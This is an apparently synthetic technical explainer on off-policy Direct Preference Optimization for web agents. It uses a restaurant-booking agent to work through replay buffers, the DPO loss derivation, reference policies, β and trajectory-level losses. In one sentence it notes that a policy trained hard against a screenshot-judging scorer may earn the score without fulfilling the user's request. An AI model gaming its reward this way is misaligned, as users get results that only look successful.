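# Off-policy Direct Preference Optimization from a replay buffer of agent trajectories, compared with on-policy preference training

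## What are trajectories, replay buffers and on-policy training?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds two outputs for the same task, one marked as better, and training raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse. DPO appeared in May 2023 and spread quickly among developers of chat models because it needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement-learning optimiser, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It also suits agents, which are language models that act over many steps on a website or a computer. For an agent, the two outputs can be two of its past attempts at a task.

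An agent changes with every training update, so an attempt recorded a thousand updates ago came from what is in effect a different model. Off-policy DPO stores recorded attempts in a replay buffer and trains on them even when they are old. On-policy training discards old attempts and has the current model make new ones. Reusing old attempts avoids having to run new ones, but they may show mistakes that the model no longer makes and miss those it has since picked up.

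### An agent that books a table

In *Agent Q*, Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to reserve restaurant tables on the live booking site OpenTable. A user might ask for a table for four at Cecconi's on May 22 at 7 p.m. The agent receives this instruction and a text version of the page open in its browser. It writes a thought, such as that the date and party size still need setting, and then a command to click on an element, type text, scroll or ask the user a question. The browser carries out the command and returns a new page, which is the agent's next observation. A booking takes 13.9 steps on average.

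At the end of the attempt, a second model, GPT-4-V, gives it a score of 1 or 0 based on a screenshot of the final page and a condensed record of the actions. The attempt gets a 1 only if the date and time, the party size and the user's details are all correct and the agent has pressed the button that completes the reservation. An agent that books for three people instead of four gets a 0, the same score as one that never finds the restaurant.

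The agent's *history* is the information it sees when it chooses an action. Putta and colleagues build it from all the agent's earlier actions plus the current page. They leave out the earlier pages because a single page can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The history serves as the state in reinforcement learning, but it is not the true state of the website. For example, the agent cannot know whether a restaurant table is free at seven until it checks.

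An *action* here is the thought and the command together. Putta and colleagues also have the agent write a plan at the first step and a short explanation after each command. Only the command is sent to the browser, but the rest stays in the history and influences later choices, so they compute the probability of the whole action.

The *policy*, written π, is the model seen as a probability distribution over actions given the history: π(a | h) is the probability that the model writes action a after history h. A *trajectory*, τ, is the full record of one attempt, with actions and observations in order. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula for a trajectory's probability, which for an agent with histories becomes

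$$p_\pi(\tau) = P(o_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; P(o_{t+1} \mid o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t, a_t).$$

The factors marked P belong to the user and the website, which supply the observations $o_t$. Training changes only the factors marked π.

### What training tries to maximise

A booking agent should succeed as often as possible without turning into a wholly different model along the way. The usual objective puts both wishes into one expression:

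$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[R(\tau)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the expected reward. R(τ) is the attempt's score, which is 0 or 1, so its average over the policy's own attempts is the success rate.

The second term is a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, π_ref, usually a frozen copy of the starting model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over actions drawn from the current policy, of the logarithm of π(a | h) divided by π_ref(a | h). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the current policy puts probability on actions that the reference policy considers unlikely. The multiplier β, the *temperature*, fixes the price of that movement. (It has nothing to do with the sampling temperature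 that controls how random a model's output is.)

An invented example shows the trade-off between raising the success rate and staying close to the reference policy. Suppose an agent has one choice left in a booking, between two buttons. The correct button leads to success 90% of the time and the wrong one 10%. The reference policy picks the correct button with probability 0.4, so it succeeds 42% of the time. A trained policy that picks it with probability 0.8 succeeds 74% of the time, a gain of 0.32, and its divergence from the reference policy is about 0.33. With β = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.03, so the change raises the objective. With β = 1, the penalty is slightly larger than the gain, so the change lowers the objective.

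Putta and colleagues say the penalty is meant to keep the policy from drifting into text unlike anything the starting model would produce. The penalty is also useful in the booking task because another model assigns the score by reading a screenshot, and a policy trained hard enough against that score may learn to earn it without meeting the diner's request.

### Where the data comes from

The policy that generated a piece of stored data is its *behaviour policy*. The data's *staleness* is the number of updates between that policy and the one being trained. If the booking agent has been updated fifty times and trains on an attempt from before the first update, the behaviour policy is the starting model and the staleness is fifty.

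A *replay buffer* stores past experience, from which the learner draws training batches. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) traces the idea to Lin's 1992 work in reinforcement learning. The buffer usually has a fixed size, with each new experience replacing the oldest, and the learner samples from it at random. One influential game-playing system from 2015 kept a million single steps. The main advantage of a replay buffer is that the learner can use each experience many times. Zha, Lai and colleagues (2019) add in *Experience Replay Optimization* that random sampling steadies training by breaking up the correlation between consecutive steps.

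Replay has been less central to language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, attributes this to the fact that a fresh answer from a language model takes only some computation, whereas older reinforcement learning often required costly interaction with an environment. This reason applies to a model answering mathematics questions, but much less to the booking agent, which has to load about fourteen pages of a live site per attempt and may reserve a real table. Putta and colleagues cite cost and danger as their reasons for avoiding methods that depend on fresh attempts.

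Between never collecting anything new and collecting before every update lie two intermediate arrangements, and the literature often runs the four together.

| Regime | Who generated the data | New attempts during training | What happens to old attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed offline dataset | Any policy, possibly an unknown one | None | All stay in use |
| Growing buffer | Successive versions of the policy | Added to the store as training goes on | They stay until they age out |
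| Rounds of fresh collection | The version that began the round | One new set per round | Discarded when the round ends |
| Fully on-policy | The current version | A new set for every update | Discarded after one update |

With a fixed dataset, the developers of the booking agent might record ten thousand attempts, switch off the browser and then train. With a growing buffer, they keep the browser running, so the next update can use attempts from every version of the agent so far. If they train in rounds, the latest version makes a few hundred attempts, they train on only those, and they discard them before the improved agent makes new ones.

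The difference between on-policy and offline training is a matter of degree. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe most of the range with a single number, s, the number of updates between refreshes of the data-generating model. At s = 1, every update uses attempts from the current policy. At s = 100, the data are fresh at the first update of each round and 99 updates stale at the last. Offline training corresponds to an infinite s. Replay buffers have a similar setting, the age at which data expire. The training system in *ReFlow* (2026) admits only samples from the most recent δ steps. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, evict old attempts by age and add replayed attempts to batches that also contain fresh ones.

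### Why "offline" and "off-policy" are different

Training is "off-policy" when the data came from a policy other than the one now being trained, and "offline" when data collection has stopped. Levine and colleagues treat "off-policy" as an umbrella term, because many off-policy algorithms keep gathering data as they learn. Training from a growing replay buffer is therefore off-policy but not offline. "Online" and "on-policy" also differ. *BPO* (2024) calls a preference training method online if it learns from samples that intermediate versions of the model produce, and on-policy only if it consistently uses samples from the version being trained. Offline training can also be on-policy briefly. If the starting model generated the fixed dataset, the first update on it is on-policy, and every later update is off-policy.

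Writers on DPO often blur the distinction between off-policy and offline training. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice...?* (2025) describes "off-policy" as optimisation on a static dataset with no further sampling, which is the definition of offline. Putta and colleagues call their training both offline reinforcement learning and off-policy. Their agent collects new trajectories at every iteration, so by the definitions above the training is off-policy but not offline. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) is more precise. It describes the data of ordinary DPO as both offline and off-policy, and methods that collect data in batches as only partially online.

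The difference matters in practice because an agent that still collects data can find out where its own mistakes lead. Levine and colleagues show this with a result about imitation. A learner gets the correct action for every situation in its data but still errs at a small rate ε per step. If it trains only on situations that another policy reached, the best available bound on its mistakes over H steps grows in proportion to H²ε. If it can also obtain correct actions for the situations it reaches itself, the bound grows in proportion to Hε. For a fourteen-step booking, ε is multiplied by 196 in the first case and by 14 in the second. One wrong click can open a page that the recorded data never included, and the agent may then keep making mistakes until the end of the task. These are worst-case bounds for imitation, not measurements of preference training, but the mechanism applies to any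 agent that learns from somebody else's route through a website.

### Three methods for comparison

*Supervised fine-tuning on successes* is the simplest way to learn from attempts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given example outputs. Here the examples are the agent's own attempts that scored 1, and failed attempts are discarded. For each remaining trajectory, training increases the sum of log π(a_t | h_t) over its steps. Putta and colleagues call this reinforced fine-tuning and point out that it has no explicit divergence penalty, so only a limit on the number of training rounds keeps the policy near its starting point. Because the method trains only on successes, it cannot learn where a failed booking went wrong.

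*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), which does use failures. The current policy makes a batch of attempts. For each action, PPO estimates an advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than expected, using a second network that predicts expected reward. It then makes actions with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, in several passes over the same batch. From the second update on, the batch comes from a slightly older policy, so PPO tracks the ratio between each action's current probability and its probability when the batch was generated. PPO clips this ratio in its objective. With the common setting of 0.2, raising a good action's probability by more than 20% does not improve the objective further. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy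 scored 0 and the best result 1, the average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. When developers apply PPO to language models, they usually also penalize divergence from the reference policy.

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network. The policy attempts the same task several times, and GRPO uses the group's average score as the expected score. If two of eight attempts at a booking succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. The usual implementation then divides these advantages by the group's standard deviation. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. The GRPO objective in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) keeps PPO's clipped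 ratio and subtracts β times the policy's divergence from a reference policy. Standard GRPO uses each attempt for one update and then discards it, as Yoo and colleagues note.

### Why DPO can run in all four regimes

PPO and GRPO estimate how the expected reward would change if the policy changed, by averaging over the current policy's own attempts. Older attempts come from the wrong distribution. A ratio of probabilities can correct for this, but the correction becomes less reliable as the current policy moves away from the one that produced the attempts. Lanchantin and colleagues were wary of this correction and ran GRPO only on fresh data, because the proof behind PPO's step-by-step correction does not carry over to an advantage computed for a whole answer.

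The DPO loss requires only two attempts, a label for the better one, and the probabilities of both under the current and reference policies. It doesn't depend on what produced the attempts, so Lanchantin and colleagues could use the same loss offline, in rounds of 5, 10 or 100 updates, and fully online at s = 1, and Putta and colleagues could use it with a replay buffer. In *online DPO*, the pairs are generated during training by the current policy or a very recent one.

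A drawback of this freedom, which Lanchantin and colleagues also note, is that no theorem ties a fall in the DPO loss to a rise in expected reward. The loss can be computed on any pair, including useless ones. Training therefore depends heavily on *coverage*, which is how well the stored attempts include the actions that a good policy would take. For example, if the requested time is full and no recorded attempt tried the nearest free slot, the buffer holds no pair in which that choice is preferred.

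## Where does the sigmoid loss come from, and what do the reference policy and temperature do?

The DPO loss comes from the objective in the previous section, expected reward minus β times the divergence from a reference policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the loss for the simplest case, where a model reads one prompt x and writes one response y. For the booking agent, this corresponds to a single decision, with the history as the prompt and the action as the response.

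### The best policy for a given reward

Suppose first that someone could supply the reward r(x, y) of every possible response. For one prompt, the task is to find the policy that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\big(\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Since r equals β·log exp(r/β), all three terms in the bracket combine into a single logarithm. The bracket then becomes −β times the logarithm of π divided by π_ref·exp(r/β). This is almost a divergence between two distributions, except that the values of π_ref·exp(r/β) do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum fixes that. The sum is the *partition function*,

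$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

and the rescaled distribution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

With these definitions, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). Z depends only on the prompt, the reward, β and the reference policy, so training cannot change it. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π and π\* are identical, so π\* maximizes the objective.

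The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the earlier example of two buttons, suppose the reference policy picks the correct button with probability 0.4 and the rewards are the success rates, 0.9 and 0.1. The best policy then picks the correct button with probability 0.597 at β = 1 and 0.9995 at β = 0.1. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the best policy approaches the reference policy as β grows, and that as β approaches zero it concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference policy can produce.

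With two buttons, computing Z takes one addition. For a language model, Z is a sum over every response the model could write. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ responses of ten tokens, so nobody can compute Z directly.

### From rewards to comparisons

Rafailov and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]+\beta\log Z(x).$$

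The reward of a response is therefore β times its log-ratio under the best policy, plus β log Z, which is the same for every response to that prompt. At β = 1, the log-ratios of the two buttons are 0.401 and −0.399, and log Z is 0.499. Adding log Z to each log-ratio gives the rewards of 0.9 and 0.1.

The other ingredient is a model of how rewards produce preferences. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons, gives the probability that a judge prefers response y₁ to response y₂ as

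$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 0.8 gives 0.69, and a gap of 5 gives 0.993.

Only the difference between the rewards matters. Because both responses answer the same prompt, both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. Writing w for the winner and l for the loser, and replacing π\* by the policy being trained, π_θ, gives the margin

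$$m_\theta=\beta\,(\rho_w-\rho_l),\qquad \rho_i=\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x).$$

Here ρ_w and ρ_l are the log-ratios of the winner and the loser. Under the model, σ(m_θ) is the probability of the label that the judge actually gave. Training makes the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(m_\theta).$$

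This is the same loss used to fit a reward model to comparisons, with β times the policy's log-ratio in place of the reward model's output. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that this form can represent any set of Bradley–Terry preferences, as long as the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. Z can be left out because adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt changes neither the preferences nor the best policy.

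### The gradient and its weight

The slope of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)). The reference probabilities are constants, so differentiating the loss for one pair gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\big(1-\sigma(m_\theta)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big].$$

A step against this gradient pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down, by equal amounts before the two effects interact through the model's shared parameters. Training can still lower the winner's probability, as a later section discusses. The factor in front, β(1 − σ(m)), determines how strongly the pair affects the update.

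Training normally starts from the reference policy itself, so every log-ratio and every margin m is zero, and the loss on every pair is ln 2, about 0.693. Each pair's gradient is weighted by 1 − σ(m), which starts at 0.5 for all pairs. This weight falls towards 0 as the policy learns to order a pair correctly and rises towards 1 if the policy moves the wrong way. Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler version without this weight and found that the language model could degenerate. In that version, pairs the policy has already learned affect the update as strongly as pairs it has not.

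Suppose that, later in training, the winner's log-ratio is +2 and the loser's is −3. The winner is then about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference policy, and the loser about one-twentieth as probable. The log-ratios differ by 5, but the effect of that difference depends on β.

| Quantity | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.5 | 5 |
| Predicted chance that a judge prefers the winner | 0.62 | 0.993 |
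| Loss | 0.474 | 0.0067 |
| Gradient coefficient at the start, β/2 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Gradient coefficient now, β(1 − σ(m)) | 0.038 | 0.0067 |

At β = 0.1, the pair's weight in the gradient is still three-quarters of its initial value. At β = 1, the weight started ten times larger but has fallen by almost 99%. A large β lets the preference count as learned after a small change in the policy, so learning stops sooner than with a small β, which requires the policy to move much further.

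The loss multiplies the difference in log-ratios by β to get the margin, so a larger β keeps the policy nearer the reference even though the loss contains no explicit divergence penalty. If judges prefer the winner 90% of the time, the correct margin is ln 9, or about 2.2, which takes a difference in log-ratios of 2.2 at β = 1 and of 22 at β = 0.1. Lambert describes the divergence in DPO as static because β and the data fix the solution before training starts, whereas a reinforcement-learning optimiser responds to each new batch. But DPO computes log-ratios only for the responses in the stored pairs, not for those the current policy writes, so on other responses the policy may drift further from the reference than β implies.

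In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) measured how β affects two models with about 7 billion parameters each. They trained each model on 64,000 pairs of answers to user instructions, with the model's starting version as the reference policy. The scores below come from AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own, and are corrected for answer length.

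| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate output |

The best values of β were five to ten times smaller than Rafailov and colleagues' default of 0.1, and close to values that did harm. Halving β from 0.02 to 0.01 lowered Tulu 2 from its best score to below its starting score. Liu and colleagues traced part of this sensitivity to single tokens. A small β left most token probabilities roughly in place but changed a few enormously. The probability of the token that ends a response fell the most, so answers grew longer. A penalty on whole responses does little to prevent this, because a large shift in one token can make little difference to the total.

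### What the reference policy does

DPO rewards the policy for preferring the winner more strongly than the reference policy does, and the margin measures this difference. If the reference policy already makes the winner 100 times as probable as the loser, a policy with the same preference has a margin of zero.

Removing the reference policy leaves a loss on the difference between the winner's and loser's log-probabilities. Liu and colleagues showed that this corresponds to rewarding randomness in the policy's output, which amounts to using a reference policy that gives every possible text the same probability, fluent or not. In their comparison on Mistral 7B, with the best β for each method, the reference-free loss scored 12.84 against DPO's 16.25, and its answers were about twice as long. It scored lower even though it ranked stored answers more accurately, giving the winner the higher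 probability in 70% of held-out pairs against 61% for DPO, so better ranking did not make the model better at writing new answers.

That experiment removed the reference policy without replacing it. Practical reference-free methods add some other restraint, such as dividing each log-probability by the response's length or continuing to fine-tune on winners. Liu and colleagues noted that several of these methods had matched or beaten DPO in other tests, so their result is stronger evidence that training needs some restraint than that it needs a frozen copy of the starting model.

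They also tried stronger models as references. Mistral 7B scored 20.25 with a later instruction-tuned Mistral model as its reference, but only 15.37 with the much larger Llama 3 70B, which was below its score with its own starting version. Tulu 2 instead improved slightly with Llama 3 and fell below its score before training with the later Mistral. Liu and colleagues suggested that a reference has to resemble the model being trained, since Tulu 2 descends from Llama 2. This is plausible, but two models and two references are too few to establish it. With the stronger reference that suited it, each model did best at a β of 1.0, which is 100 times the best value with the starting model as reference for Mistral 7B and 50 times for Tulu 2. A β tuned for one reference policy may therefore be badly wrong for another.

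Later work has focused on pairs where the reference policy gives the loser a higher probability than the winner. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with β = 1. The reference policy's log-probability is 3 lower for the winner than for the loser, and training has narrowed the gap to 1. The margin is therefore 2 and the weight has fallen to 0.119, although the loser is still 2.7 times as probable as the winner under the policy being trained. The paper calls this "premature satisfaction". In a widely used preference dataset, the reference policy gave the loser the higher probability in about 45% of pairs, even when the reference policy had itself been trained on preferences. The proposed method sets the reference policy's log-probability gap to zero on these pairs and leaves DPO unchanged on the others. In the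 example, this raises the weight to 0.731. Across two tests of instruction-following, the method improved scores by an average of 41% relative to DPO.

Whether the original behaviour is a fault depends on the goal. If judges prefer the winner 88% of the time, a margin of 2 is exactly right, and the best policy under the original objective still favours the loser in this example because the reference policy favoured it so heavily. A chat developer may accept that to stay close to the starting model. But if the booking agent's starting model strongly favours a wrong button, a policy that still favours that button is little better.

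A frozen reference also limits what repeated training can do. Suppose developers replace the reference policy with the latest policy after each round. Each round then multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so ten rounds at β = 1 lead to the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. In the two-button example, the probability of the correct button would rise from 0.597 after one round to 0.9995 after ten. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, proved that, when preferences follow a strict and consistent order, replacing the reference policy fully each time drives the policy towards producing only the top-ranked response. (They write β for the reciprocal of the β used here.)

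A frozen reference policy's log-probabilities for the stored responses never change, so developers can compute them once before training and save them. Lambert estimates that this halves peak memory use. In Agent Q, Putta and colleagues instead used the probabilities recorded when the agent acted, which changes the reference policy itself, as a later section explains.

### Why the sampling policy drops out

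The derivation involves a reference policy, a reward and a judge, but not the behaviour policy, which generated the two responses, so the reference policy does not have to be the behaviour policy.

To see why the behaviour policy can be irrelevant, consider the loss with unlimited data. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that minimising it is the same as minimising

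$$\sum_{x,\,y,\,y'} n(x,y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(p(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\Big\|\,p_\theta(y\succ y'\mid x)\Big),$$

where n is the number of times the data compares y with y′, p is the judge's true preference probability, and p_θ is the probability that the policy implies through its margin. The behaviour policy affects only the counts n. At π\*, every implied probability equals the true one, so every term in the sum is zero. Multiplying zeros by different counts leaves them at zero. Data from last year's booking agent and data from today's would therefore lead to the same policy.

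This is the theoretical justification for training on a replay buffer. Rafailov and colleagues relied on it when they trained on public preference datasets instead of collecting new responses. Where possible, they used the model that had written the responses as the reference policy. When that model was unavailable, they first fine-tuned another on the winning responses to reduce the mismatch between the reference policy and the data.

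### When the licence holds

The argument holds only if the comparisons cover every response, the model can represent π\*, the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, and there are enough labels to determine the true preference rates.

The most obvious problem is missing responses. Suppose a page has three buttons and the stored data compares only the first two. A policy that presses them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has the same loss as one with probabilities 0.06, 0.03 and 0.91, because both make the first button twice as probable as the second. The loss therefore doesn't constrain how often the agent presses the third button. For this reason, theorists usually assume *full support*, meaning that the behaviour policy gives every response a positive probability. The reference policy needs full support too. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*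 (2025) proves that, among the responses in the data, the trained optimum gives a positive probability to exactly those that the reference policy could already produce.

Full support is not enough if the model cannot represent the best policy. Gopalan and colleagues constructed an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter, and raising it makes A more probable and B less probable relative to C. The model starts with equal probabilities, for an average reward of 2. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO correctly learns to favor A over C, but this also makes B, the best response, less probable. At β = 1, the probabilities become about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the average reward falls to about 1.85. If the comparisons are mostly between B and C, training lowers the parameter instead, and B becomes the most probable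 response. The labels are accurate and unlimited in both cases, so the choice of pairs alone determines whether training helps. Real language models have billions of parameters, but they still cannot set the probability of every possible text independently.

Preferences may also fail to fit the Bradley–Terry model. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards can reproduce their choices. Chen and colleagues show that, in general, DPO matches each response's average win rate against the opponents that the behaviour policy supplies. In this cycle, a behaviour policy that mostly writes B gives A a high average win rate, and one that mostly writes C gives B a high average win rate. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion without assuming Bradley–Terry preferences. DPO shifts probability towards responses that are more common among the winners than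 among the losers, and the result may differ greatly from what reinforcement learning on a reward would produce.

Task scores of 0 and 1 raise a subtler problem. In the two-button example, the success rates are 0.9 and 0.1. If we keep only the pairs in which one attempt succeeded and the other failed, the correct button wins 81 of every 82. These labels fit the Bradley–Terry model, but the reward that fits them is the logarithm of the odds of success, not the success rate, so the reward gap between the buttons is 4.4 instead of 0.8. At β = 1, DPO would therefore choose the correct button with probability 0.98, whereas the policy that maximises success rate minus the divergence penalty chooses it with probability 0.597. The same β thus lets DPO move much further from the reference policy than the original objective would.

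The last requirement is the hardest to meet with stored attempts. Estimating how often a judge prefers one response to another takes many labels for the same pair. A booking agent's action includes a written thought, so the same pair of actions may never recur, and most pairs have only one label. With one label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. The trained policy then depends on the learning rate, the number of updates and the particular pairs in the buffer, and therefore on the policies that generated those pairs. The later comparison with on-policy training covers how harmful this is when data is limited.

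## How is the loss extended from one response to a many-step trajectory?

The loss derived above compares two responses to one prompt. A booking attempt alternates about fourteen actions with pages that the website supplies, so comparing two attempts requires the earlier formula for the probability of a whole trajectory, with its policy factors π(a_t | h_t) and environment factors P. The website reacts to a click in the same way whichever model made it, so a recorded trajectory has the same P factors under the current policy as under the reference policy. Dividing one probability by the other removes them:

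$$\log\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t,\qquad \rho_t=\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid h_t).$$

*Trajectory-level DPO* puts this sum in place of the single response's log-ratio:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\rho^w_t-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\rho^l_t\Big).$$

Putta and colleagues use this loss to train a version of their agent that learns only from final scores, with successful attempts as winners and failed ones as losers. Computing the loss doesn't require knowing how the website works.

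A language model also assigns probabilities to the text of the pages it reads. Developers *mask* these observation tokens, leaving them out of the sum, because the website wrote them. The pages stay in the history and influence the probability of each action, but only action tokens count towards the loss. Without the mask, training would also make the winner's web pages more probable and the loser's less probable, and a page of a hundred thousand tokens would outweigh an action of a few sentences. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, describe masking as the main change needed to move from chat to tool use. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same rule to reinforcement learning.

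### When the sum of log-ratios matches the reward

The environment's probabilities always cancel, which makes the loss computable, but whether minimising it leads to the best policy depends on what that policy's log-ratios add up to.

To find the best policy over many steps, start from the last action and work backwards. Let V(h) be the highest expected score the agent can still achieve from history h, minus the divergence penalties it will pay on the way. Let Q(h, a) be the same quantity once the agent has committed to action a, before the next page appears. Then Q(h_t, a_t) is the average of V(h_{t+1}) over the pages that might come next, and after the last action V is simply the score R. Each step is now a single-prompt problem with Q as its reward, so

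$$\pi^*(a\mid h)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(h,a)-V(h)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad V(h)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)\,e^{Q(h,a)/\beta}.$$

V(h) is the β log Z of the single-prompt derivation, but two booking attempts soon reach different pages, and each history has its own Z. Under the best policy, β times the log-ratio of an action equals Q(h_t, a_t) − V(h_t). Adding this up over an attempt and rearranging gives

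$$R(\tau)=\beta\sum_{t}\rho^*_t+V(h_1)+\sum_{t}\Big(V(h_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V(h_{t+1})\mid h_t,a_t\big]\Big).$$

The values of the intermediate histories mostly cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The value of the starting history remains, along with a sum of how much better or worse each new page was than the agent could have expected.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out the case without luck by treating each token as an action and the text so far as the state. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so the luck sum is zero. If both answers also start from the same prompt and run to their natural end, V(h_1) cancels between them and the loss is exact. Each token's log-ratio is then its advantage, up to the factor β, even though judges compared only whole answers. They gave a 2.8-billion-parameter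 model, trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, a summary with two planted errors: a salary offer changed from 38,000 to 250,000 dollars and an entry-level job changed to a management position. The token log-ratios changed noticeably at both errors and little elsewhere. This is encouraging for agents, which also get one score for many actions, but it is a hand-picked example rather than a measurement.

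Xiong and colleagues added messages from outside the model. Their agent solves mathematics problems by writing Python code and reading the output. The same code always returns the same output, so the luck sum is again zero. With repeated rounds of fresh data, their training raised a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH set. They state that the loss is valid only when the history determines the next observation. If a person or another model writes the replies, the luck sum acts as a bias. With probability at least 0.9, its size is at most four times the square root of the sum of the steps' variances. They suggest training a second network to estimate V and subtracting the luck, but DPO was meant to avoid that kind of extra model.

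On a live booking site, an attempt's score depends partly on luck. Suppose the agent searches for a table at seven, and one is free half the time. In one attempt it finds a table and books it, and in another it finds none and tells the user so. The scores differ by 1 entirely because of luck, but the loss attributes the difference to the agent's actions. If the two searches were identical, their terms cancel, and training makes the agent less likely to report that the restaurant is full. The probabilities at that history must add up to 1, so some other action becomes more likely, although none of them can produce a table. A replay buffer makes this worse because two attempts at the same request recorded a week apart may have faced different availability. Pairing attempts at two different requests would be worse still, because V(h_1) would no longer cancel and the loss would partly reward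 the agent for getting the easier booking.

Agent developers usually accept this error. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (2026) ignores randomness in the outcomes of actions "for simplicity", and *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* assumes deterministic transitions.

The leftover terms also disappear if judges compare *regret*, as *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) assumes. Regret depends on the advantages of the actions taken, not on the total reward. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses this model with a KL penalty, which makes each advantage equal to β times a log-ratio. The loss is then exact even when the environment is random. Such a judge would not penalise the agent because a restaurant was full, but Agent Q's screenshot scorer does, so its labels follow reward.

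### Attempts of different lengths

A sum of log-ratios over steps grows with the number of steps. Suppose the winner took 5 steps and the loser 20, and training has lowered the log-probability of every recorded action by 0.2 nats, so that each action is 18% less probable than under the reference policy. The winner's log-ratios add up to −1 and the loser's to −4, which gives a margin of 3β. At β = 1, the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.049, and the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen by over 90%. Yet the agent's choices have not improved. Every recorded action has become less likely by the same factor, and the margin is positive only because the loser has more actions.

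Some downward drift of this kind is normal. Rafailov and colleagues point out that, for actions drawn from the reference policy, the average log-ratio equals minus the divergence of the reference policy from the current one, so it is negative whenever the two policies differ.

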